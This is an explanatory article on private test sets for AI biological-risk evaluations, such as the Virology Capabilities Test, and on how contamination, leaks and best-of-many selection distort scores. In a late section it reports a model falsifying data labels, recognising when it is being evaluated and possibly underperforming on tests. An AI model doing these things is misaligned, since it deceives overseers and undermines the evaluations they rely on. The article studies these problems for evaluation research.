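# Private Evaluation Datasets in AI Safety Testing for Biology, Chemistry and Other Sensitive Sciences

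## What is a private evaluation dataset?

A private evaluation dataset is a collection of test questions for AI models that its owner shares only with named parties. In biology, chemistry and nuclear science, many of these datasets test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The companies that train the models (developers) run such tests before a release, as do contractors, non-profit groups and government institutes. The public usually sees the scores but not the questions.

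An item is one question or task in the dataset, such as finding the mistake in a description of a failed laboratory experiment. Each item has an answer key, which may be a list of correct options or a marking rubric for free-text answers. The evaluator runs the test by giving the items to the model, comparing its responses with the key and calculating a score. Developers then publish results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, usually when they release the model.

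A high score is a bad sign on a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model can do something harmful, but a good sign on a safeguard test, which measures whether it refuses harmful requests. A report on one model may include both kinds of test, and readers who confuse them will misread the results.

Owners keep items secret for several reasons. If a question and its answer enter a model's training data (contamination), the model may reproduce the answer, and the score would no longer measure skill. Some questions are also an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. For example, a good question about growing a dangerous virus may reveal part of the method. Owners can also have a financial reason, because a firm that has paid specialists to write and check several hundred questions loses something it could sell or license once those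 questions are online.

### Degrees of access

Anyone can download a public set. A semi-private set is unpublished, but evaluators have sent its items to outside companies' models, and those companies may have logged the items. Only named parties may see the items in a private set. Some owners also keep a holdout, a part of the test that they withhold even from those parties to detect leaks. A government can restrict access further by classifying a set, which limits it by law to people with security clearance.

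How much a test score shows can depend on whether the test set is public or semi-private. ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, has both kinds of test set. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that it replaced a chart of public-set scores with semi-private ones. It also acknowledges there that it had trained the model on a reshuffled mix that included the public test puzzles, so a high score on those puzzles would have shown very little. Anthropic had not trained the model on the semi-private set.

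"Private" and "proprietary" mean different things. A proprietary dataset belongs to an organisation that controls its use, but the owner may still publish it, for instance under a licence that forbids commercial use. A group of institutes could also keep a dataset private without any of them claiming to own it. Many datasets are both private and proprietary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes results on one of these, an uncontaminated collection of experiments testing which candidate proteins bind to 43 target proteins.

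### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known private test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its main author is SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns* also credits the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC with the original study.

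SecureBio wanted to measure the practical knowledge that virologists pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how it recruited question writers, partly by talking to people at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. It asked for at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six. The 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question under double-blind conditions, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

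A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Topics include isolating viruses, altering their genes and growing them in tissue culture. VCT leaves out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous even for a restricted test. Laboratories use all the remaining techniques daily for beneficial research, so SecureBio cautions that VCT does not measure hazardousness as such. It measures whether a model can give troubleshooting advice that normally takes years of training to give, and that is equally useful for developing a vaccine or a weapon.

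The marking is strict. In the multiple-response format, the test-taker sees four to ten statements and must select all the correct ones and none of the incorrect ones. The developer Reflection gives the rule in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If $S_i$ is the set of correct statements for question $i$ and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set that the model selects, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{S}_i = S_i]$$

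where the bracket counts 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. Low percentages on VCT are therefore less embarrassing than they look.

Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), even though SecureBio gave each of them only questions from their own declared specialities. OpenAI's o3, the leading model in spring 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions those virologists had answered. SecureBio's explanation is that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and that models have learned this consensus from their training data while individual experts often miss it. If that is right, VCT partly measures agreement with a panel, which is valuable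 in a laboratory but not quite the same as being correct.

| Test-taker | Year | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 2025 | 22.1% | Subsets matched to each expert's speciality |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | Full test |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 2026 | 52.0% | Full test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, launch candidate | 2026 | About 54% | VCT, without OpenAI's Codex agent software |
| Beam | 2026 | 52% | Text-only part of a revised version, on which experts scored 21.1% |

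Developers get VCT by arrangement. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on the test, quotes Anthropic as stating that major laboratories share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. SecureBio also runs the test itself on developers' models. Reflection, which is not among the largest developers, scored its own model, Beam, and 12 others in-house, which requires the answer key as well as the questions. VCT is private because only certain people may hold it. It is also semi-private, because evaluators have put its items to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others.

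The name VCT also covers more than one set of questions. The version that Reflection used dates from 24 July 2026 and has 279 questions, of which 107 need no image. The original had only 101 text-only questions, so SecureBio must have added or reworked some as well as cutting others. OpenAI tests on 350 "fully held-out" virology questions from SecureBio, more than either version contains, but cites the same 22.1% expert baseline. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gave scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models in May 2026, when the highest score in SecureBio's own testing was GPT-5.5's 52.0%. A gap of a few points between two published VCT scores may come from the subset of questions or the test settings, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it does.

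### One test from start to finish

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 is a useful example because both SecureBio and OpenAI wrote about it. SecureBio had access from 2 to 9 April 2026, about two weeks before the release. OpenAI supplied two checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development, and switched off the biological content filters that normally block hazardous requests. The model's trained refusals stayed in place, so the versions SecureBio tested had some safeguards, but fewer than the public product.

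SecureBio ran four knowledge tests on the later checkpoint at its highest reasoning setting, repeating each test at least ten times. The model scored 52.0% on VCT, 56.2% on a test of everyday molecular biology methods, and 64.7% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers viruses that an expert panel had identified as especially worrying. It scored 53.2% on World-Class Biology, a set of 96 free-text questions about things that only a few specialists know. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists World-Class Biology among its non-public tests.

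The rest of the suite tested what the model would do as well as what it knew. Two sets of computer tasks, ABC-Bench and ABLE, had it write code and operate biological design software. A safeguard test, BioTIER, used 542 prompts, including some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. Three SecureBio biologists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the checkpoints.

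Refusals make a dangerous-capability test hard to score. A model that refuses a question gets no credit for it, even if it could have answered correctly. GPT-5.5 refused nothing on VCT, but Anthropic's Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. SecureBio therefore also calculates accuracy over only the questions a model answered. This helps, but it can compare two models on different questions, because they may refuse different ones. On ABLE, GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to conclude much.

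SecureBio compares models with people by reporting the share of its experts that a model outscores. On VCT, GPT-5.5 outscored all of them, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 also outscored every expert on the other three knowledge tests, except for one in World-Class Biology who had answered just two questions. These percentiles are based on a limited number of people, many of whom took only part of a test, so they don't establish that a model is better than every expert.

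OpenAI summarised SecureBio's findings in its model report, published on 23 April, and SecureBio also published its own report. The two accounts differ on at least one point. OpenAI wrote that the checkpoints had stronger guardrails than its previous leading model, while SecureBio described their behaviour as consistent with that of GPT-5.4 and drew no clear conclusion from BioTIER because the filters were off. Both accounts acknowledge that SecureBio did not test systematically for jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get around refusals. SecureBio's general policy is to publish independently where disclosure is appropriate. Under its published principles, developers can see a draft and flag confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable results.

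OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group on 26 June 2026. For this next assessment, SecureBio also received a "railfree" variant without the trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts the launch candidate at about 54% on VCT, where higher scores are more concerning. This was a record and again above every expert. After the limited release, SecureBio ran BioTIER on the model with its safeguards. The model answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, a middling rate given that the best models refuse more than 90%.

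### How a score feeds a release decision

Question-and-answer tests have considerable influence on these decisions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that they made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. VCT was among the three most common.

A developer can base a decision on such a score by setting a rule-out threshold, a score below which the evaluator concludes that a dangerous capability is absent. If a model troubleshoots experiments much worse than a working virologist does, it is unlikely to substitute for one, and the developer can release it with ordinary protections. A score above the threshold removes one reason to think the model would not help a novice make a weapon, but it does not show that the model would.

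In May 2025, Anthropic could "no longer confidently rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons, because the model did better on its tests. A summary of the weapons section of the *System card* lists a virology test with images among the evaluations behind that judgement. The company released the model under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the risk was too close to exclude, though the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* allows the company to relax the measures if later tests show that the model falls short of the threshold. By the time of Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum*, the company was running "rule-out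 evaluations" for the next level up, ASL-4.

Once models outscore every expert on VCT, an expert-level threshold no longer rules any of them out. All the models that OpenAI compared on SecureBio's virology questions beat the expert baseline. OpenAI treats GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, Sol as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggers a set of safeguards. That classification would be the same whether the latest model scored 52% or 54%.

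Some other thresholds still separate models, and much depends on which experts provide the baseline. The 22.1% virology baseline is for individuals working alone. On a test of errors in published laboratory protocols, OpenAI uses an expert consensus score of 54%, and every model it tested scored lower. On an unpublished set about hands-on knowledge, the consensus baseline is 80%. GPT-5.5 scored below that with refusals excluded, while the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. For the protein-binding test, OpenAI proposes 50% as the level of concern, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%.

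VCT can still show how fast models are improving, and SecureBio now runs a public dashboard that tracks scores and should show when a test has hit its ceiling. It is less clear what a high score means for a novice working in a laboratory. The non-profit Active Site studied this in a randomised trial, described by Hindustan Times, that gave 153 people with little biological experience tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four of those with AI assistance completed the core tasks, against five in the group that had only the internet. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The trial took place in 2025, so it cannot settle what newer models would do, but it does show why developers treat a high VCT score as grounds for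 precaution rather than as proof of danger.

### Who holds private sets

Every kind of evaluator keeps unpublished items, and several may build a set together. The consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science developed virology tasks with SecureBio for Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, according to an unofficial online summary headed *SecureBio*. In the government row below, CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI reports CAISI's overall finding on GPT-5.5 without a score, and does not describe the scenarios as classified.

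| Holder | Example | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench | 52 laboratory protocols written by experts, with three questions on each |
| Contractor | Gryphon Scientific's question set, made with OpenAI | Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting |
| Non-profit | SecureBio's World-Class Biology | 96 free-text questions on rare specialist knowledge |
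| Government | CAISI's biology tests of GPT-5.5, as OpenAI describes them | Hypothetical national-security scenarios that test technical help to biology experts |

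## How far does privacy prevent contamination?

Keeping a test private blocks the usual ways that its questions get into training data. It doesn't guarantee that the score measures skill, because training on similar questions can also raise a model's score, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### How published items reach a model

Developers train models on text from a large part of the web, so a test that anyone can download will probably end up in the training data unless somebody removes it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, lists other sources of contamination: web pages that quote test questions, synthetic data built from those questions, and public datasets that include the test portion of a benchmark. A model can also learn the answer from a reworded or translated copy of a question. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which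 describes a training corpus in 36 languages, warns that translated items can get past simple text matching and still inflate scores.

Leaked items can raise scores substantially when they enter fine-tuning, a smaller round of training that follows the main one and often uses questions paired with answers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies each of six entire benchmarks. The contaminated model averaged 53.3% across those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the clean one. On two of the six, it also beat a model fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples.

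This can happen by accident. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the test questions from a logic benchmark, word for word, in one of the datasets used for its later training. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. A developer that buys training data from a supplier runs the same risk, and may know less about where the questions came from.

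A model with web search can also find published answers during the test. Google (2026) blocked sites that might carry benchmark results, such as huggingface.com, when it ran Gemini 3 Deep Think with search on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

A private set closes these routes while it stays private, since outsiders have no file to download, quote or translate. The main remaining exposure is the testing itself. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that an evaluator who runs items through a developer's own interface shows them to the developer in plain text.

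### Canary strings and overlap searches

Developers have two common ways to keep published items out of training data. One is the canary string, a unique marker that a test's owner puts in the test files so that developers can find and delete any document containing it. If a finished model can reproduce the marker, some marked documents were probably in its training data. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the marker works only if the people training the model look for it and act on it. It can't stop a developer who wants to train on the test, and it fails when someone copies a question without the marker.

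A blog post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 can reliably output the canary string of BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, and concludes that Google likely trained on a broad set of benchmark data. That may be right, but the string alone is weak evidence, because a web page that discusses BIG-bench can contain it without any of the benchmark's questions.

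The other method is an overlap search. *K2-Horizon* indexes every run of eight consecutive words or word fragments in the test items, then looks for the same runs in each training document. Rare runs count for more than common ones, and short items have to match more closely than long ones. The developers delete any document that scores 0.85 or higher. Even in the worst-affected part of their data, only 0.026% of documents matched. But they acknowledge that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated items, so the figure may be low partly because the search missed contaminated documents.

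Spiesberger and colleagues measured what such searches miss. They looked for "semantic duplicates", meaning training examples with different wording that would still teach a model to solve the test item. In Olmo 3's data they found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a competitive programming benchmark, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises. They then applied the filtering methods that several developers have published. They report that no single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and that all the methods together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

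I would expect no better from any text filter on MBPP, where a typical exercise is to flatten a nested list.

Any large body of code contains that exercise many times. A question about a laboratory technique that virologists seldom write down should have far fewer equivalents online, so these percentages probably overstate the problem for a test like VCT.

An overlap search also needs the text of the questions, so a developer that does not hold a private set cannot search its training data for leaked copies. Outsiders can instead test the model for signs that it has memorized the questions. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT reword questions from two public mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, then compared how well 31 open models predicted the original and reworded text. A model that predicts the original much better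 was probably trained on it.

About half of the 31 models showed signs of having trained on the benchmarks' training portions, which developers may legitimately use but often did not document. Evidence of leaked test questions was weaker. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly completed every sampled five-word sequence in 25 examples from the MATH test set. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that when they compare the training and test portions, a model that has seen both can look the same as one that has seen neither.

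### How much leaked items raise a score

Suppose that a share $c$ of a test's items has leaked. The model's true accuracy is $a$, and its accuracy on leaked items is $m$. Then

$$\text{observed score} = (1-c)a + cm$$

If 30% of a test's items have leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 40% that gets 95% of the leaked items right will score 56.5%, which is 16.5 points above its true accuracy. The clean items contribute $0.7 \times 40\% = 28\%$ and the leaked ones $0.3 \times 95\% = 28.5\%$.

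The inflation equals $c(m-a)$, so a leak raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's. The same leak would add only 1.5 points for a model with a true accuracy of 90%. Even a very small leak can push a score past a nearby threshold. If ten of VCT's 322 questions leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 20% would be expected to score 22.3%, just above the expert baseline.

The value of $m$ depends partly on how often the model saw the leaked items. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems to the training text. Each model had to write out a solution rather than choose from a list of answers.

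With up to 10 copies in their training text, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies would be about 2% of all its training text, which is a very large share. The same number of copies raised scores more for larger models.

A finer measure picked up much smaller doses. Schaeffer and colleagues recorded each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text of the correct solutions better, and fitted the curve

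$$\mathcal{L}(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

where $C$ is the computing power spent on training, $R$ is the number of copies, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however much computing power a developer spent. With no copies, $E$ was 3.594. With 316 copies it was 0.0347. Even a single copy took almost all the models below 3.594, so on this measure one leaked copy was worth more than unlimited training on clean text. This did not translate into many more correct answers until the number of copies was much higher.

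The gains came from memorisation. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to the baseline. Making the model's choice of words more random lowered scores most for heavily contaminated models, in some cases by a factor of 40. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect of the leak.

These findings are hard to apply to a leading model. Schaeffer and colleagues caution against direct extrapolation, since they tested one benchmark and their models were tiny by current standards. Without contamination, their models could solve almost none of the problems, so the study did not test how memorization combines with real skill. A leading model might need fewer exposures to remember an item, but it also trains on far more text, which would dilute a leak.

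### Comparing old questions with new ones

An evaluator who cannot inspect the training data can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model's score drops. The best-known example is GSM1k, a private replica of the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write its 1,205 problems without help from language models.

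Such a comparison works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones, so the team matched the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. When people were shown four old problems and one new one and asked to pick the odd one out, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, other annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two models that predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

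Some models still scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse across almost all versions and sizes. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even the affected models could solve many of the new problems, so contamination explained only part of their apparent skill. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still got more than half of the new problems right.

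Zhang and colleagues also planned for a leak of their own test. They had to send the questions to outside companies' models, so they held back a small set of questions that never appeared in the test. They promised to publish everything by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

When new problems appear regularly, comparing a model's scores on older and newer ones can reveal contamination, as a replica can. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) recounts how OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on Codeforces problems and said there was no contamination. Others then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the recent ones.

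OpenAI has since run this kind of check itself, on a dangerous-capability test in cybersecurity. *ExploitBench* (2026) measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, released in September 2026, scored 100%. Because of "contamination concerns", OpenAI then built a second set, containing 20 serious flaws from June to August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The scores below come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

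| Model | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits on the run) |

Astra's 61-point drop may not be entirely due to contamination, because the two sets differ in other ways. The original targets only V8, while the new set also requires attacks to work in official Chrome releases. OpenAI notes that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a full attack under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. The set is also small, so each flaw is worth five points.

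By the inflation formula, if 39% were Astra's true accuracy on the original test, it could reach 100% only if every item had leaked and it had got every one right from memory. That is possible, because the older flaws were all public, but greater difficulty could explain some or all of the drop. OpenAI's announcement reports no checks like GSM1k's with human solvers and older models, so nobody can tell how much of the 61-point drop came from each cause. The results on the new set do show that Astra can attack recent flaws and that its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol does not depend on the older questions.

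### Which way the error runs

On most benchmarks, contamination makes a model look better than it is. In safety testing, it can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the test.

| Test | Items and correct responses leak into training data | Developer knows the items and filters or trains against them |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | Model looks more dangerous | Model looks safer |
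| Safeguard test | Model looks safer | Model looks safer |

On a dangerous-capability test, a model that has memorised answers looks more capable of harm than it is. The developer may then add unnecessary safeguards, which is a wasteful but cautious mistake. A leak from a safeguard test is worse. If the training data includes the harmful prompts along with the approved refusals, the model may refuse those exact prompts but still answer the same requests when they are reworded.

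A developer that knows the test items can also lower a dangerous-capability score. It could remove the documents that answer the virology questions from its training data, or train the model to refuse those questions. Removing hazardous material in general may make a model safer, but if the filter fits the test more closely than it fits the hazard, the score falls further than the danger does. This can happen without bad faith, because a team that repeatedly adjusts its filters and checks them against the same test will tend to fit them to that test.

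Keeping the items in a dangerous-capability test from the people who train the model is therefore at least as important as keeping them from the public. A developer can keep its own unpublished test off the web, as OpenAI does with TroubleshootingBench, but outsiders have to trust the company to keep it from its training teams.

Holdouts can also help with safeguard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests in which AI attackers wrote the prompts. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not have learned to resist that attacker's prompts directly. The comparison with older models is less informative because the attackers had written their prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that low refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are to be expected.

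### What secrecy cannot prevent

A developer can train a model on questions like those in a private test without seeing the test. For example, SecureBio has published VCT's format and topics, so a company could pay virologists to write hundreds of similar troubleshooting questions.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much this kind of training can raise scores. They split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories, into two halves, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half, and tested it on both. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half, including the one the model had never seen. In a more realistic version, only 4 in every 10,000 training examples were duplicates, a rate the researchers had estimated from real training data. Scores on unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points.

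Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, which suggests that the models had become better at the test without becoming much better at reasoning. But the evidence for MuSR is weaker than it looks. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark, so its scores might not have reflected a real improvement. The researchers also found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so they had to create their own.

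This result appears to conflict with that of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models gained nothing on reworded problems, but the set-ups were very different. Schaeffer's team trained very small models from scratch on raw copies of the test, while Spiesberger's team fine-tuned a capable 7-billion-parameter model on worked reasoning from a stronger one. The second set-up is closer to how developers improve their models today.

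A holdout from the same test would not expose this problem, because scores on the held-out questions rise as well. A test of the same skill, written by different people in a different format, would be more likely to expose it. If the improvement does carry over to real laboratory problems, the model has become more capable and its higher score is accurate.

Secrecy also cannot stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, because a question it has never seen can still look like an exam question. A blog post on Gemini 3, which Google released in late 2025, reports that the model often identified a situation as a test when it was not. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5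 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%.

Apollo tested Astra for deception and sabotage. In one test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a far lower rate than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100. Apollo believes that low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way, given how often Astra recognised the tests and how little time Apollo had. OpenAI writes that when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, the results "can be treated similarly to contaminated evals".

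More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' work, and Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them. It is also unclear how much this awareness changes what a model does. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. The institute was still testing whether this affected Astra's actions.

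All of this evidence comes from tests of behaviour. Recognising a knowledge test such as VCT does not give a model the answers, so it cannot raise the score as a leak can. It could lower the score if the model then gave worse answers than it could, and on a safeguard test it could make the model refuse more readily than it would for an ordinary user. In both cases, the model would look safer than it is, no matter how well the evaluator had protected the questions.

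## How do private questions leak or wear out?

Testing a closed model means sending the questions to the company that built it, so a private test begins to lose its secrecy the first time somebody uses it on such a model. A test can also wear out without any question leaking, because a developer who chooses between versions of a model by their scores on the test will tend to pick a version that suits that particular test.

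### Exposure during testing

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so test questions arrive there in plain text, and the evaluator can't see whether the developer logs them. With an open-weight model, evaluators can avoid this problem by downloading the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and running the test on their own machines. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading closed model's weights to protect a test. They propose secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected parts of a computer, as a solution.

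The usual substitute is a contract in which the developer promises not to keep the questions. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, requires such an agreement from every company whose models it tests. It still acknowledges that some items in its semi-private set may leak over time. Trask and colleagues also warn that contracts and no-logging systems might not stop questions from leaking accidentally into later training. ARC Prize also turns off web search during tests, because a model searching for help with a puzzle could leak it to the web.

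Logged questions can help a developer raise a model's test scores even without an answer key. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Companies that serve their own models there can collect every question those models receive. The researchers fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks benefited little. Arena questions are mostly everyday requests, so the gain on a virology test could be much smaller. However, a developer with a log of virology questions could also pay virologists to answer them.

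### Keys, feedback, contractors and staff

A leaked answer key saves the developer that expense. Item-level feedback, which shows which questions the model got right, can also reveal much of the key. On VCT, only an exact match gets credit, so a "correct" mark confirms the model's whole selection of statements. An "incorrect" mark rules out only one of the many possible selections.

Even total scores leak information about the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a contestant in a machine-learning competition could use them to raise their score without any skill at the task. If every answer is yes or no, the contestant can submit many sets of random answers, keep the sets that score better than chance, and take a majority vote among them on each question. Each of those sets matches the key slightly more often than not, and the vote combines these small advantages. In the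 paper's simulation, only 4,000 of 12,000 answers counted towards the score. The final submission scored well above chance on those 4,000 and stayed at chance on the other 8,000.

Leaks through contractors are harder to monitor. According to its *System card*, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 partly on data from labelling services and paid contractors. A firm or freelance biologist could write test questions for one client and training examples for another, and might reuse an idea or reword an old question. The clients probably wouldn't notice, because neither sees the other's data.

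Staff also change jobs and take their knowledge of the questions with them. ARC Prize requires its board and staff to disclose past or pending employment at a company whose models it tests, and keeps them out of decisions about that company. This deals with bias in testing and publication, but former employees may still remember the puzzles.

### Picking the best of several versions

Suppose that no question leaks, and a developer has 27 versions of a model that are all equally good. Each has a true score of 50% and takes a test of 322 items, the size of the original VCT. Their measured scores will differ by chance, because the test contains only a sample of the questions that somebody could have asked. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

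$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{322}} \approx 2.8\%$$

where $p$ is the true score and $n$ is the number of items. If the errors are independent, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. The developer would pick a version with a score of about 55.6%, although it is no better than the rest. With two versions the expected inflation is 1.6 points, with ten it is 4.3, and with 100 it is 7.0. A test with four times as many items would halve all these figures.

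Assuming independence probably overstates the inflation, because versions of one model share most of their training and tend to fail on the same questions. Blum and Hardt saw a similar pattern in a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions. When they divided the test data in different ways, the scores of the top 50 submissions mostly rose and fell together. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.8, the best of 27 versions would score about 2.5 points too high.

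That is still more than the roughly two points that separate GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.6 Sol on VCT. SecureBio reported VCT results for only one checkpoint of GPT-5.5, so its own testing could not have involved this kind of selection. But a developer that holds the test can score as many versions as it likes before choosing one. Repeating the test ten times averages out variation between runs, but a version that happens to suit these 322 questions keeps its advantage.

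Reporting the highest score on a dangerous-capability test is the cautious choice. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.5 during training, and for many of these tests it reports the highest score from any snapshot. If a developer instead chose which version to release because it had the lowest score, the model would look safer than it is. Picking the highest score on a safeguard test also makes a model look safer than it is.

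### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's organisers let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues used data collected between January and March 2025 to identify 27 unreleased Meta models on the Arena in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. They found another 16 on its leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten on the main leaderboard.

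Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's private models, so the count does not show how much Meta gained, if anything. To gauge the possible gain, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the difference. A developer could still keep the higher score and move up four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

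The size of the gain a company could get from dozens of versions is less certain. The study reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place, but a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in another. More versions should produce a larger gain, so at least one of these figures needs explaining. Eight of the 13 authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. The study discloses this and the private versions that Cohere submitted for it.

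Users of the Arena write new questions every day, so there is no fixed list for developers to steal. Developers can still inflate their scores by submitting several versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Submitting more versions also exposes more of the questions. When Singh and colleagues submitted three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

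### When each score shapes the next version

In the example with 27 versions, the developer had built them all before seeing any scores. In practice, teams often look at a score, change the model and test again. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and it can do much more damage.

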